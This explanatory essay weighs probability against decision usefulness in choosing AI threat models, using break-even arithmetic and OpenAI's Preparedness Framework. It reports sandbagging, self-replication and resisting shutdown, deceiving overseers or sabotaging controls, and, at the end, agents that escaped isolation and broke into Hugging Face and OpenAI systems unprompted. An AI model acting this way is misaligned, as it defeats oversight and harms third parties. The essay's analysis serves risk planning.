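# Should AI threat models be judged by probability or by decision usefulness?

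## What a threat model is for, and two ways to judge one

In AI safety, a threat model is an account of who or what could cause a given harm with or through an AI system, by which steps, and how bad the harm would be. AI developers, regulators and emergency planners use threat models to decide what to test for and what to guard against. A system that can write code, plan experiments and hold a conversation has more possible misuses and failures than any organisation could examine, so somebody has to pick a few. Some people who work on AI risk would choose threats mainly by how likely they are, weighted by the harm they would do. Others would choose mainly by whether thinking about a threat leads to a better decision, even when nobody can say how likely it is.

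A common example is the novice who wants a biological weapon. A person with some scientific training but no weapons expertise asks an AI model for help, gets help they could not easily have found elsewhere, and makes and releases a disease agent that kills people. A developer that plans around this threat will run evaluations (tests of what a model can do) to measure how much the model helps non-experts, and will add safeguards such as filters that block certain answers. A health ministry with the same worry might draw up an emergency plan for an outbreak with no natural source. If the developer were worried about a state weapons programme instead, it would need to test whether the model helps experts invent something new, and it would learn little from a reassuring result on the novice test.

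A scenario is one specific course of events, such as a biology graduate acting alone, next year, with a model that anyone can download. Planners use scenarios for rehearsal or for estimating risk, and one threat model covers a great many of them. Usage of the term "threat model" varies. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) usually keeps "threat modeling" for cases with an adversary who means to do harm. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from the research organisation METR, uses the term more widely and counts automated AI research and misaligned models among the threat models that developers cover.

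Many large developers publish their choice in a frontier safety framework, the company's policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. METR counted twelve such policies in December 2025, nine of them with capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a described level of AI ability that triggers stronger safeguards when a model reaches it, and the threat model supplies the description. OpenAI's framework at that time set one at the point where a model could give a novice meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. A developer can apply that test without estimating how many such novices exist. Applying a risk threshold requires an estimate, because the threshold is a maximum acceptable level of risk, stated as likelihood and severity, such as no more than a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of an attack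 that kills a thousand people.

The choice of scenarios can also be haphazard. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) says that most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios.

### Three questions about risk

Much of the vocabulary for ranking threats comes from nuclear engineering. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, treated a risk analysis as the answer to three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? The answers fill the rows of a table, each with a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*, and the risk is the whole set of rows:

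R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}

The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) adds a fourth question, about the time horizon. A 1% probability means little unless we know whether it covers a year or a century.

Some invented numbers show what the table can do. Suppose that at most one of these three events will happen in the next decade:

| Scenario | Probability | Deaths | Probability × deaths |
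|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 10 | 1 |
| B | 2% | 100 | 2 |
| C | 0.1% | 10,000 | 10 |

A planner who looks only at likelihood puts A first. One who multiplies likelihood by harm puts C first, so "choose by probability" need not mean ignoring rare disasters. Kaplan and Garrick still disliked the multiplication, because it treats a rare catastrophe and a frequent mishap as equal whenever their products match. They preferred to keep the full curve, which gives the chance of at least a certain amount of damage. Here that chance is 12.1% for ten deaths or more, 2.1% for a hundred or more, and 0.1% for ten thousand.

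"Possible", "plausible" and "probable" mean different things. An event is possible if nothing known rules it out. It is plausible if it passes a minimum test of credibility, usually that someone can describe a coherent causal path to it. Its probability is a number for a stated period, which may come from past frequencies, a model or expert judgement. The novice attack is plausible in this sense, but that barely narrows the range of its yearly probability. Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from an industry body of large AI developers, likewise says that a risk can be credible and still unlikely. British government planners use plausibility to write a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst version of a risk that they still consider plausible after excluding highly unlikely extremes.

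Some researchers give "plausible" a more technical meaning. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of AI behaviour, such as strategic deception, by how well each measured what it set out to measure and how far its results would carry over to real use. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that supporting evidence exists but has serious flaws. A hurried reader could easily misread the phrase as a claim that loss of control is unlikely.

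There is experimental evidence that people blur "plausible" with "probable". In *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025) showed 264 graduates diagrams of the forces behind COVID-19 deaths and UK house prices. They then asked each graduate for a high and a low future value that would be "probable", "plausible" or "surprising", using only one of the three words per person. For house prices, the average gap between the high and low values was roughly £75,000 under "probable", £90,000 under "plausible" and £190,000 under "surprising". For COVID-19 deaths, the difference between "probable" and "plausible" was not statistically significant. The participants were volunteers from an online panel, and biosecurity specialists might distinguish the words more sharply. Still, a committee that admits only "plausible" scenarios may be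 filtering by likelihood without noticing, and without writing down a number that anyone could challenge.

### The case for probability

The probability-first view is that planners should select and rank scenarios mainly by how likely they are, weighted by their harm. The main reason is that staff who spend a month on one threat can't spend it on another. Touzet and colleagues argue that scenarios without estimates cannot support real trade-offs. With estimates, an analyst can compare a biological attack with a cyberattack, find the step at which AI adds most to the danger, and put the safeguard there. Analysts can also check an estimate against trials and incidents and revise it, which is much harder to do with a scenario described only in words.

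People on this side fear that vivid stories will drive planning. Uuk and colleagues, who take loss of control seriously, accept that societies would exhaust their resources if they tried to mitigate every imaginable risk. *Dark Speculation* (2025), which proposes combining imagined AI scenarios with numerical estimates, warns regulators that a scenario exercise in which the world ends does not by itself justify the strictest rule. Someone with enough imagination could write such a scenario for almost any technology.

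Kaplan and Garrick thought the objection that nobody has the data for probabilities rested on a misunderstanding. They used "frequency" for what repeated trials would show and "probability" for a degree of belief. A probability of 0.632 means being as confident in an event as in drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower from a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000, and the same scale works for an event that has never happened. On their account, someone with too little data can use only probability. In practice, a developer that declines to estimate the novice threat still spends some amount on it, and that amount makes sense only given some rough view of the odds.

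Another objection is that any finished list of scenarios leaves some out. Critics of a 1975 US study of reactor accidents had made this complaint, arguing that the real list is infinite. Kaplan and Garrick answered by adding a row called "other" for everything nobody had thought of, and estimating its probability from the fact that nothing in it had happened yet. They also pointed out that the alternatives to building reactors have unlisted scenarios too. Derbyshire and colleagues reply that acknowledging unknown outcomes does not stop them from being a surprise. Both seem right, because the extra row makes the arithmetic complete but no one can design a safeguard against a scenario nobody has identified.

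### The case for decision usefulness

Decision usefulness is how much considering a scenario improves a choice that someone can make. On the decision-first view, planners should select scenarios mainly by whether they expose a weakness in a plan or would change what people do. Suppose a developer's whole defence against the novice consists of filters and account bans on its own servers. A scenario in which thieves copy the model and run it elsewhere exposes the weakness. If the fix is cheap, it may be worth making whether the chance of theft is 1% or 20%. A very likely scenario can be useless for planning if every available option would handle it equally well. In general, a probability estimate matters to a choice only when it could fall on either side of the break-even probability, above which a precaution is worth its cost.

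Some people worry that judging threat models by probability will hide serious threats. Analysts assign probabilities from what is known at the time, so, as Derbyshire and colleagues point out, a low figure for an extreme outcome may reflect limited knowledge more than real safety. Busy readers who see that figure in a table then disregard the outcome. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, goes further and argues that when knowledge is this limited, advice based on predictions can often undermine trust and hinder good decisions. Developers have partly accepted the point. The Frontier Model Forum report says that some risks are potentially catastrophic enough to justify including low-probability scenarios, though it also tells developers not to become overly speculative.

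An inventive enough analyst can find a scenario that breaks any plan, so showing that a scenario exposes a weakness does not establish which weaknesses deserve money. Planners of this school can compare options without settled probabilities. Some look at regret, which is how much worse the chosen option turns out than the best option for what actually happened. Others look for a robust strategy, one that does acceptably well across many different futures though it may be best in none. But somebody still has to decide which futures to compare, and that decision can still depend on a judgement about likelihood.

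The two views overlap more than their names suggest. Kaplan and Garrick conclude that the purpose of quantifying risk is always to serve a decision, and that no risk is acceptable except as part of an option with its own costs and benefits. Few decision-first planners would spend time on a scenario they thought impossible. The disagreement is over whether planners should estimate probabilities first and use them to decide which scenarios get attention, or first find the scenarios that would change their plan and only then estimate the odds. The better order depends largely on how good the estimates are.

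### Deep uncertainty

Probability estimates for AI are often poor, and sometimes the problem is more than a wide margin of error. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the research institute RAND, describes deep uncertainty as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, what the probabilities are, or how to value the outcomes. The novice case could involve all three. One specialist may think attackers are held back by a lack of written knowledge, and another by a lack of practical laboratory skill, so they will interpret the same evaluation result in opposite ways. Neither knows how many people would try. They may also disagree about how to weigh a small chance of a massacre against the drug research that the same model speeds up.

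Deep uncertainty includes situations where, in practice, well-informed people look at the same evidence and arrive at different probabilities. This casts doubt on a premise of the probability-first case, Kaplan and Garrick's claim that two rational people with the same evidence must arrive at the same probabilities.

AI makes the problem worse, partly because there are few past events to count. Nuclear engineers can often start from records of how frequently components fail, whereas the Frontier Model Forum report notes that numerical estimates for frontier AI often come from consulting experts. Having few past events need not rule out analysis. Nuclear weapons have been used in war only at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, yet the National Academies committee still thought that analysts could learn from near misses, models, data on similar systems and careful expert judgement, provided they admitted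 that large uncertainties remained.

The speed of AI development is harder to work around. Ziosi and colleagues blame it for the lack of a stable scientific consensus on frontier AI. The evidence that Uuk and colleagues graded came from systems available up to mid-2025, which were a generation behind the most capable ones when the paper appeared in October 2026. An estimate that is sound for the model researchers tested can therefore be wrong for the one on sale.

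Adversaries also learn from their attempts. Touzet and colleagues give the example of phishing, where an attacker's first hundred failures shape the next attempt, so a model that treats each attempt as independent will understate the danger. If every attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in a hundred attempts is about 9.5%. If the attacker improves so that the chance doubles after every 25 attempts, the probability is about 31%. When a developer blocks one route, some attackers will try another, so each scenario's probability depends partly on the plan it was supposed to inform.

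A developer can measure how well a model answers biology questions far more reliably than it can estimate how many people would use the answers to kill, so one threat model may combine solid numbers with guesses. Three things are therefore worth checking when an organisation chooses its threats. The first is what a scenario needs to be included, which might be a describable path, some evidence or a minimum probability. The second is what determines its weight once included, which might be likelihood, severity or the size of the gap it exposes in a plan. The third is which decision depends on it, such as whether to release a model, add a safeguard or pay for a stock of vaccines, because a scenario's ranking hardly matters if no decision depends on the scenario.

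## When a probability changes the decision: a worked example

Suppose a government is considering a precaution against an AI-assisted attack. An attack in the next ten years would cause a loss L of $100 billion. The precaution costs C whether or not an attack comes, and it would prevent a share r of the loss, here one half, if one does. Experts' estimates of the probability p of an attack in that period range from 0.1% to 5%. These figures are invented, and the example leaves out complications such as repeated attacks, but it is enough to show when the experts' disagreement matters.

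### The break-even probability

Without the precaution, the government's expected loss is pL. With it, the government pays C and still has an expected loss of p(1 − r)L. Buying is the better choice when

C + p(1 − r)L < pL

which simplifies to C < prL. The precaution is therefore worth its cost when p is above the break-even probability:

p* = C / (r × L)

In the example, r × L is $50 billion. If a cheap precaution, such as a programme of security audits, costs $20 million, its break-even probability is 0.04%. Even the most sceptical expert's estimate, 0.1%, is above that, so all the experts should support the audits, although their estimates differ by a factor of fifty.

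If the precaution costs $2 billion, the break-even probability is 4%, so the experts' disagreement changes the decision. An expert who puts the probability at 5% should buy the precaution. For an expert who puts it at 0.1%, the precaution is worth only $50 million, and paying $2 billion would be a serious waste.

Now suppose no available action reduces the loss, so r is zero. Then no probability is high enough to justify paying for any of those actions. The probability still affects whether to look for new options. At 5%, discovering a $2 billion precaution that halves the loss would be worth $500 million to the government, but at 0.1% it would be worth nothing.

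Mueller and Stewart applied the same arithmetic to US homeland security spending in an extract from their book *Terror, Security, and Money*. By 2009, annual spending was about $75 billion higher than before the attacks of September 2001. They assumed, generously, that the extra money removed 45% of the risk. Even then, it would break even only if the country would otherwise suffer 1,667 successful attacks a year like the one attempted in Times Square in 2010, or more than four a day. We can doubt that attacks would be so frequent without a precise forecast of terrorism. The result depends on the kind of attack they chose, since their figures imply a loss of about $100 million each time. For attacks a thousand times as costly, the break-even rate would be fewer than two a year.

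The share r deserves as much attention as p but often gets less. If the $2 billion precaution prevents only a tenth of the loss, its break-even probability rises to 20% and every expert should reject it. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, by the economist Charles Jones (2025), shows the same issue. In its baseline case, the risk of extinction from AI is 1%, spending can remove at most half of it, and the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP. With a risk of 0.5%, the best level falls to 8.3%, and when a low risk combines with ineffective spending, it can fall to zero. Jones's simulations vary one measure of effectiveness from 0 to 99%, a range so wide that it suggests nobody knows the true value. The model also shows a limit of the audit example. When a government can choose how much of a precaution to buy, experts who all agree that it should buy some may still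 need a probability to decide how much.

Sometimes a rough range is enough to make a decision. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein discusses Knightian uncertainty, in which people can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. In his example, a rule costs $100 million and brings benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. Regulators should adopt it even if they know nothing about where in that range the benefits will fall. But if costs and benefits could each be anything from zero to $900 billion, regulators cannot use break-even analysis to decide.

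### When a better estimate is worth paying for

Research on a probability is worth paying for only if the result could change the choice. Economists call the average amount by which the research improves the choice the value of information. For the $20 million audits, a study that could only move the estimate between 0.1% and 5% has no value, because the government would buy the audits whatever the study found.

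For the $2 billion precaution, however, a better estimate could change the decision. Suppose the government thinks the right figure is either 0.1% or 5%, and gives each an even chance. Its average estimate is 2.55%, which is below 4%, so without further research it should decline. A study that revealed the right figure would have an even chance of changing that decision, in which case the government would gain $500 million on average by buying. The study is therefore worth up to half of that, or $250 million.

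A more precise estimate does not always help. A study that cut the experts' range to between 0.1% and 3% would settle the question, since every number in that range is below the break-even point, but a narrower range of 3% to 5% would leave it open because the break-even point lies inside it. If r is the larger unknown, the government would do better to test the precaution than to commission another survey about the threat.

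Waiting for research is also risky, because the attack may come first. US regulatory guidance in force until 2023 told agencies to consider deferring a decision while they gathered data, and it acknowledged that delay has drawbacks. Sunstein points out that the same lack of data that makes delay attractive usually prevents anyone from calculating whether it is worthwhile.

### Choosing without a probability

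Some planners would rather compare regrets than use the experts' numbers. For the $2 billion precaution, suppose that an attack either will come or won't.

| | Threat is real | Threat is not real | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | Total cost $52 billion, regret 0 | Total cost $2 billion, regret $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Do not buy | Total cost $100 billion, regret $48 billion | Total cost 0, regret 0 | $48 billion |

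Minimax regret is the rule of choosing the option with the smallest maximum regret. Here that means buying, whatever the probability. The rule is attractive when experts can't agree, because a government can follow it without deciding which expert to believe.

But the rule has a probability hidden inside it. With these two states of the world, the largest regret from buying is C and the largest regret from not buying is rL − C. Buying wins whenever C is less than half of rL. That is exactly what a planner would do who minimised expected losses and believed that the attack had a 50% chance, ten times the most worried expert's figure. An older rule, maximin, is more cautious still. It means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and it takes no account of what the precaution wastes if the threat never appears. The highest price that the government would pay for the precaution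 differs enormously between the rules:

| Rule | Highest price |
|---|---|
| Lowest expected loss, at 0.1% | $50 million |
| Lowest expected loss, at 5% | $2.5 billion |
| Minimax regret | $25 billion |
| Maximin | $50 billion |

The government can also apply regret to the experts' range, by working out how much it would lose on average from choosing wrongly at each end. If it buys and the right figure is 0.1%, it is worse off by $1.95 billion. If it does not buy and the right figure is 5%, it is worse off by $0.5 billion. Minimax regret now favours not buying. The first regret table gave the opposite answer because it left out the experts' shared view that an attack is unlikely. Robust decision making, a planning method that often uses regret, compares far more than two futures.

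### Pascal's mugging

A rule that ignores probability also rewards people for inventing threats. Suppose a consultant claims, without evidence, that an AI will cause $100 trillion of damage unless the government buys a particular $2 billion device. Minimax regret favours buying the device because the regret from wrongly ignoring the claim would be so large. A rival consultant could then win the next contract by claiming a larger figure.

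Using expected losses does not fully solve the problem either. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named the problem "Pascal's mugging", and Bostrom (2009) wrote it as a dialogue in *Pascal's mugging*. A mugger who has forgotten to bring a weapon asks Pascal for his wallet, which holds 10 livres, and promises to bring back more money tomorrow. When the mugger raises the promise to 20,000 livres, Pascal answers that such a large repayment is also much less likely. The mugger then claims to have magical powers. Pascal thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has these powers and will use them to keep any promise, however extravagant. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life for the wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal. The expected gain is 100 happy days and the loss is one, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

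Arguably, Pascal's mistake was to abandon his first answer. Raising the claimed loss from $100 billion to $100 trillion cuts the break-even probability of a $2 billion precaution from 4% to 0.004%. The larger claim therefore makes a better case for the precaution only if it is more than a thousandth as likely as the smaller one, and the consultant has given no reason to think it is. This reply is weaker when there are good reasons to believe the stakes are large. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* replaces the mugger's magic with plausible facts about humanity's long-term future and tiny but realistic chances of affecting it.

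Planning for AI catastrophes doesn't have to rest on stakes like these. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already implies governments should spend much more on reducing catastrophic risk. They object that one prominent argument from the value of the far future would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today.

The usual defence against invented threats is to require that threats be credible. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, whose work Sunstein discusses, would apply maximin only when reliable probabilities are missing, people care little about what they give up, and the worst outcome is unacceptable. He adds that the threats must be realistic. Sunstein objects that anyone who dismisses an outcome as unrealistic has already made some judgement about its probability. The objection seems correct, but it weakens the test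 only a little, because a planner can be confident that one threat's probability is below one in a million without knowing whether another's is 1% or 5%.

Without a credibility test, minimax regret doesn't even guarantee caution. We could add a third state to the table, in which there is no threat but the device malfunctions and causes a $100 billion disaster. The largest regret from buying would then rise to $102 billion, while the largest regret from not buying would stay at $48 billion. Under minimax regret, the government should refuse to buy the device because of a scenario as baseless as the original threat.

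### Detail makes a scenario more convincing and less likely

A detailed, sensible scenario can mislead people because they often judge it more likely than a simpler version of the same scenario. This error is called the conjunction fallacy. Two things can't be more likely to happen together than either one is to happen at all, so each added detail either lowers a scenario's probability or leaves it unchanged.

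In the best-known demonstration, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983, *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*) described a woman called Linda to 142 students. She was 31, outspoken and very bright, and had cared about social justice as a student. They asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. The second answer cannot be more probable, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it. Some may have taken "bank teller" to mean one who was not a feminist. But when the researchers added "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" to the first option for another group, 57% still rated the feminist bank teller more probable.

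Their experiment with forecasters is closer to what threat modellers do. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and the geometric mean of their answers was 0.14%. The other group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations, and their mean was 0.47%. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break, and they rated the two events together more than three times as likely as a break from any cause. The blog post *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that each group saw only one version, so nobody could have taken the shorter one to mean a suspension without an invasion.

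In the $2 billion example, the fallacy does little harm, because both of the forecasters' answers are far below the break-even probability of 4%. It would matter for a precaution with a break-even probability of 0.3%, because the answer for the longer story would justify it but the answer for the shorter one would not.

Planners still need detailed scenarios, because a warning that "AI might help someone make a weapon" is too vague to suggest a safeguard. If a scenario describes a particular kind of attacker ordering particular materials, planners can see where a supplier could refuse the order. Tversky and Kahneman accepted that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible. They objected to using scenarios as the main way of estimating probabilities, partly because a story follows one smooth path, while a careful plan can fail in many separate ways, each of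 them unlikely.

One solution, proposed in *Dark Speculation*, is for one team to write catastrophe scenarios with plenty of causal detail while insurance underwriters independently estimate their likelihood and cost. The proposal is modelled on an official US exercise in which insurers estimate their losses if a car bomb with 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 o'clock on a Tuesday morning. The chance of exactly that event is practically zero, but the insurers learn something about their exposure to similar bombs in similar places, and a precaution would usually cover those too. The p in the formula should therefore be the probability of any event the precaution would help with, which can be far higher than the probability of the scenario that inspired it.

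### Reasons for assuming the worst

Some researchers in AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, deliberately assume the worst. Buck Shlegeris's 2021 post *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* separates several reasons for doing this that people tend to confuse. Shlegeris says he confused two of them himself until shortly before writing it. The arithmetic supports some of these reasons more than others.

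The best reason to take a rare failure seriously is that an intelligent adversary may search for it. If ten clever people check a misaligned AI's proposed actions for traps, the AI will look for a trap they will miss, so it is little comfort that dangerous actions are rare. Suppose that one action in 10,000 gets past the checks. An attacker who makes 50,000 random attempts has a better than 99% chance of finding one, and an attacker who searches intelligently needs fewer attempts. But Shlegeris argues that blocking some but not all of a misaligned AI's strategies achieves very little. In the formula, r then stays near zero until the last strategy is blocked, so the break-even probability for a partial fix can be extremely high. An intelligent adversary can therefore make a threat more credible and also make a partial precaution against it not worthwhile.

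People often confuse this with the worry that training will produce a misaligned system because most of the systems it could produce are misaligned. Shlegeris says that the training process is not an adversary. If half of the systems it might find were aligned, it would have an even chance of producing an aligned one. The worry is therefore an ordinary claim about probability, and people who raise it should give skeptics evidence of how common misaligned systems are. The planning fallacy, people's tendency to be too optimistic about their own projects, is likewise a reason to raise an estimate, but it doesn't justify doing without one.

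Cryptographers assume that a spy reads every message, although usually nobody is listening. They do this because a method that works under that assumption also works in every easier situation. A comment on *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* adds that the worst case is often much simpler to think about than a realistic one. This reasoning holds whenever the general solution costs little more than a narrower one, as with the $20 million audits, where no estimate in the range could change the answer. It fails if protecting against the worst case means giving up most of the technology's benefits.

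Shlegeris also suggests working where effort makes the most difference. If humanity's chance of success follows an S-shaped logistic curve as alignment research progresses, a little extra research helps most when the chance is 50%, about 25 times as much as at 1% or 99%. People who think catastrophe is unlikely should then concentrate on situations worse than they expect, and people who think it is likely should concentrate on better ones, so the argument doesn't support pessimism in general. We also have to multiply the benefit of work in a situation by the probability that the situation arises. A situation where work helps 25 times as much is a poor target if it is 100 times less likely.

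Many threats are individually unlikely. For example, a terrorist might join the workers who label an AI's training data and poison the data. Shlegeris doesn't consider this very likely, but he guesses that a hundred other failures are about as plausible and thinks some people should work on preventing them all. Suppose each has a 0.05% chance of causing the $100 billion loss, independently of the others. A precaution that halves the loss from one of them is worth at most $25 million. The chance that at least one of the hundred happens is about 4.9%, so a single precaution that halves the loss from all of them, perhaps better monitoring, is worth about $2.4 billion. The case for considering far-fetched scenarios is therefore much stronger when one precaution covers many of them.

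### Precautions that cause harm

So far the precaution has cost only money. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) objects that precautions create dangers of their own. The strongest version of the precautionary principle demands regulation even when nobody can show that an activity is likely to do significant harm. Sunstein argues that this version forbids everything, including inaction, because every option carries some risk.

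The formula can account for this. Suppose a $20 million filter stops AI models from answering certain biology questions and has a 2% chance of delaying a vaccine, which would cost $10 billion. The expected harm from the delay is $200 million, so the filter's full cost is $220 million and its break-even probability rises from 0.04% to 0.44%. The experts who all agreed about a $20 million precaution now disagree about this one, so their estimates of the attack's probability affect the decision again.

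Maximin, the policy of eliminating worst cases, gets harder to defend as the list of threats grows. Sunstein imagines a society facing as many as a thousand possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with serious but lesser hazards, some of them 90% likely. If the society follows maximin, it may spend everything on the first few catastrophes and have nothing left for the likely hazards. If it applied maximin to AI, it would also give up large gains in health, safety and income. Sunstein's earlier article *Maximin* (2020) concludes that for regulators the rule is generally more likely to reduce well-being than to increase it, and warns that strict regulation can prevent "miracles", the unlikely but enormous benefits of a new technology.

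Sunstein accepts some worst-case planning, and considers strong protective measures reasonable when the probability of a real catastrophe is unknown and waiting would be imprudent. These measures make most sense when the worst outcome is far worse than the alternatives and avoiding it means giving up little. Regulators can often judge both conditions without a probability. The security audits easily meet them, but the biology filter might not. Before buying the filter, the government would need to know how much useful research it would block.

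## OpenAI: five tests for which risks to track

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, decides which AI catastrophes to prepare for without first estimating how likely they are. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, a policy first published in December 2023, the company tracks any AI ability that creates a risk passing five tests. Tracking means testing each major new model for the ability and preparing safeguards for when a model crosses a capability threshold.

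| Test | What OpenAI asks | What the answer tells us about |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Can someone identify a causal path from the ability to severe harm? | Credibility |
| Measurable | Can OpenAI build or adopt evaluations that closely track the potential for that harm? | Usefulness to a decision |
| Severe | Could it kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage? | Harm |
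| Net new | Was the outcome out of reach, at that scale, for that attacker or at that cost, with the tools of 2021? | Usefulness to a decision |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Would people feel the harm at once, or have no feasible way to remedy it? | Harm and usefulness |

The last column is an interpretation, since OpenAI doesn't sort its tests this way. Measurability is the oddest of the five tests because it has nothing to do with how dangerous a threat is, so a threat could be both likely and catastrophic and still fail it. OpenAI needs this test because its safeguards start when a model crosses a threshold, which only works if someone can tell when the model has crossed it.

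The net-new test is about whether an AI developer's choices make a difference. If a terrorist group could already carry out an attack with a search engine and a textbook, withholding an AI model's help would prevent little of the loss, so *r* in the break-even formula would be low. OpenAI compares against 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so a threat doesn't drop off the list just because rival chatbots can help with it too. Under a separate rule, if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, but it must announce the change, judge that overall risk will not meaningfully rise, and remain more protective than the rival.

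The requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable selects threats that a developer has to prepare for before the harm occurs. A slow, reversible harm might be just as large, but a developer has some chance of noticing it and responding.

None of the tests requires a probability, although the plausibility test comes closest. OpenAI considers likelihood later, when it decides whether to release a model. At that point, its Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, reviews the ways the model could cause severe harm, the evidence for each safeguard and the risk that remains. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but the framework has no numerical limit for the remaining risk.

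The severity test makes it easier to manage without a probability. Suppose a threat could cause $200 billion in losses and a precaution would prevent half of them. If the precaution costs $20 million, its break-even probability is 0.02%, so OpenAI could justify it with only a rough idea of the odds. But if halting a model's development would prevent the same share and cost $10 billion, the break-even probability would be 10%. OpenAI therefore reserves its most expensive responses for models that have reached a dangerous level of ability or that it expects to do so. Evidence of that ability raises the probability of harm, although OpenAI never has to write the probability down.

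### Which risks passed

Three categories passed all five tests in April 2025. Each has a High threshold, for abilities that significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and a Critical threshold, for abilities that could create a route to severe harm with no ready precedent.

| Tracked category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make a biological threat without human intervention |
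| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important software flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, for instance by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

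OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before it releases a model rated High in biology or cybersecurity. If a model is rated Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

The self-improvement category shows how loosely OpenAI can apply the plausibility and severity tests. OpenAI says it worries that new abilities and risks could emerge faster than its oversight can handle. This worry is reasonable, but OpenAI doesn't trace a path from it to thousands of deaths, as it can for a biological weapon.

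Five other abilities became research categories. OpenAI thought they could contribute to severe harm but did not meet all the tests.

| Research category | What a model might do | OpenAI's potential response |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy | Carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction | Require a report on safeguards against misalignment if the model is High or Critical in a tracked category |
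| Sandbagging | Perform differently in safety tests from how it performs in real use | Use tests that overcome this, or assume a cautious upper bound on its ability |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources | Make this a tracked category |
| Undermining safeguards | Deceive its overseers or sabotage the controls on it | Require safeguards that still work despite this, if the model is High or Critical in a tracked category |
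| Nuclear and radiological | Help someone create a nuclear or radiological threat | Strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government |

OpenAI did not list which tests each untracked risk failed. For nuclear weapons, the obstacle was largely that nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting, which makes the risk hard to measure. OpenAI considered the threat models for long-range autonomy and for replication too immature. It also said that some of the untracked abilities don't cause harm directly but could weaken the safeguards against tracked risks.

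For every research category, OpenAI committed to developing the threat model, working on better measurements and sharing summaries of its findings where feasible. The Safety Advisory Group would review the results and could recommend changes. But no research category had its own High or Critical threshold, so a model's ability to act alone, however strong, could not by itself trigger the halt that a Critical rating would.

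OpenAI had tracked persuasion under the earlier framework but removed it from the list. It judged that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, and that many of the problems needed societal solutions. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would instead handle persuasion through restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of influence operations.

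OpenAI says that Meta's Frontier AI Framework partly informed its five tests. In the early 2025 version, Meta started with the catastrophic outcomes it wanted to prevent and worked back to the abilities that might cause them. Meta had counterparts to four of OpenAI's tests but no separate test for measurability, although it did want threat scenarios it could simulate. Its list was still shorter than OpenAI's, covering only cybersecurity and chemical and biological threats. So a developer without a measurability test won't necessarily track the risk of AI systems escaping control.

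Google DeepMind looks for foreseeable paths to severe harm and sets a "critical capability level" at the minimum ability a model would need to follow one. In September 2025, five months after OpenAI moved persuasion out of its framework, Google DeepMind added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation. It also described an exploratory approach to models that might undermine human control. The two companies had access to much the same public evidence about persuasion, so their decisions probably differed more because of what they wanted a framework to do than because of how they estimated the danger.

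### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, often by running programs or using the internet. OpenAI was evaluating the agents' hacking skills and had reduced their safeguards to see their full abilities. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that nobody had instructed the agents to target Hugging Face. They got past the controls that should have isolated them and also compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

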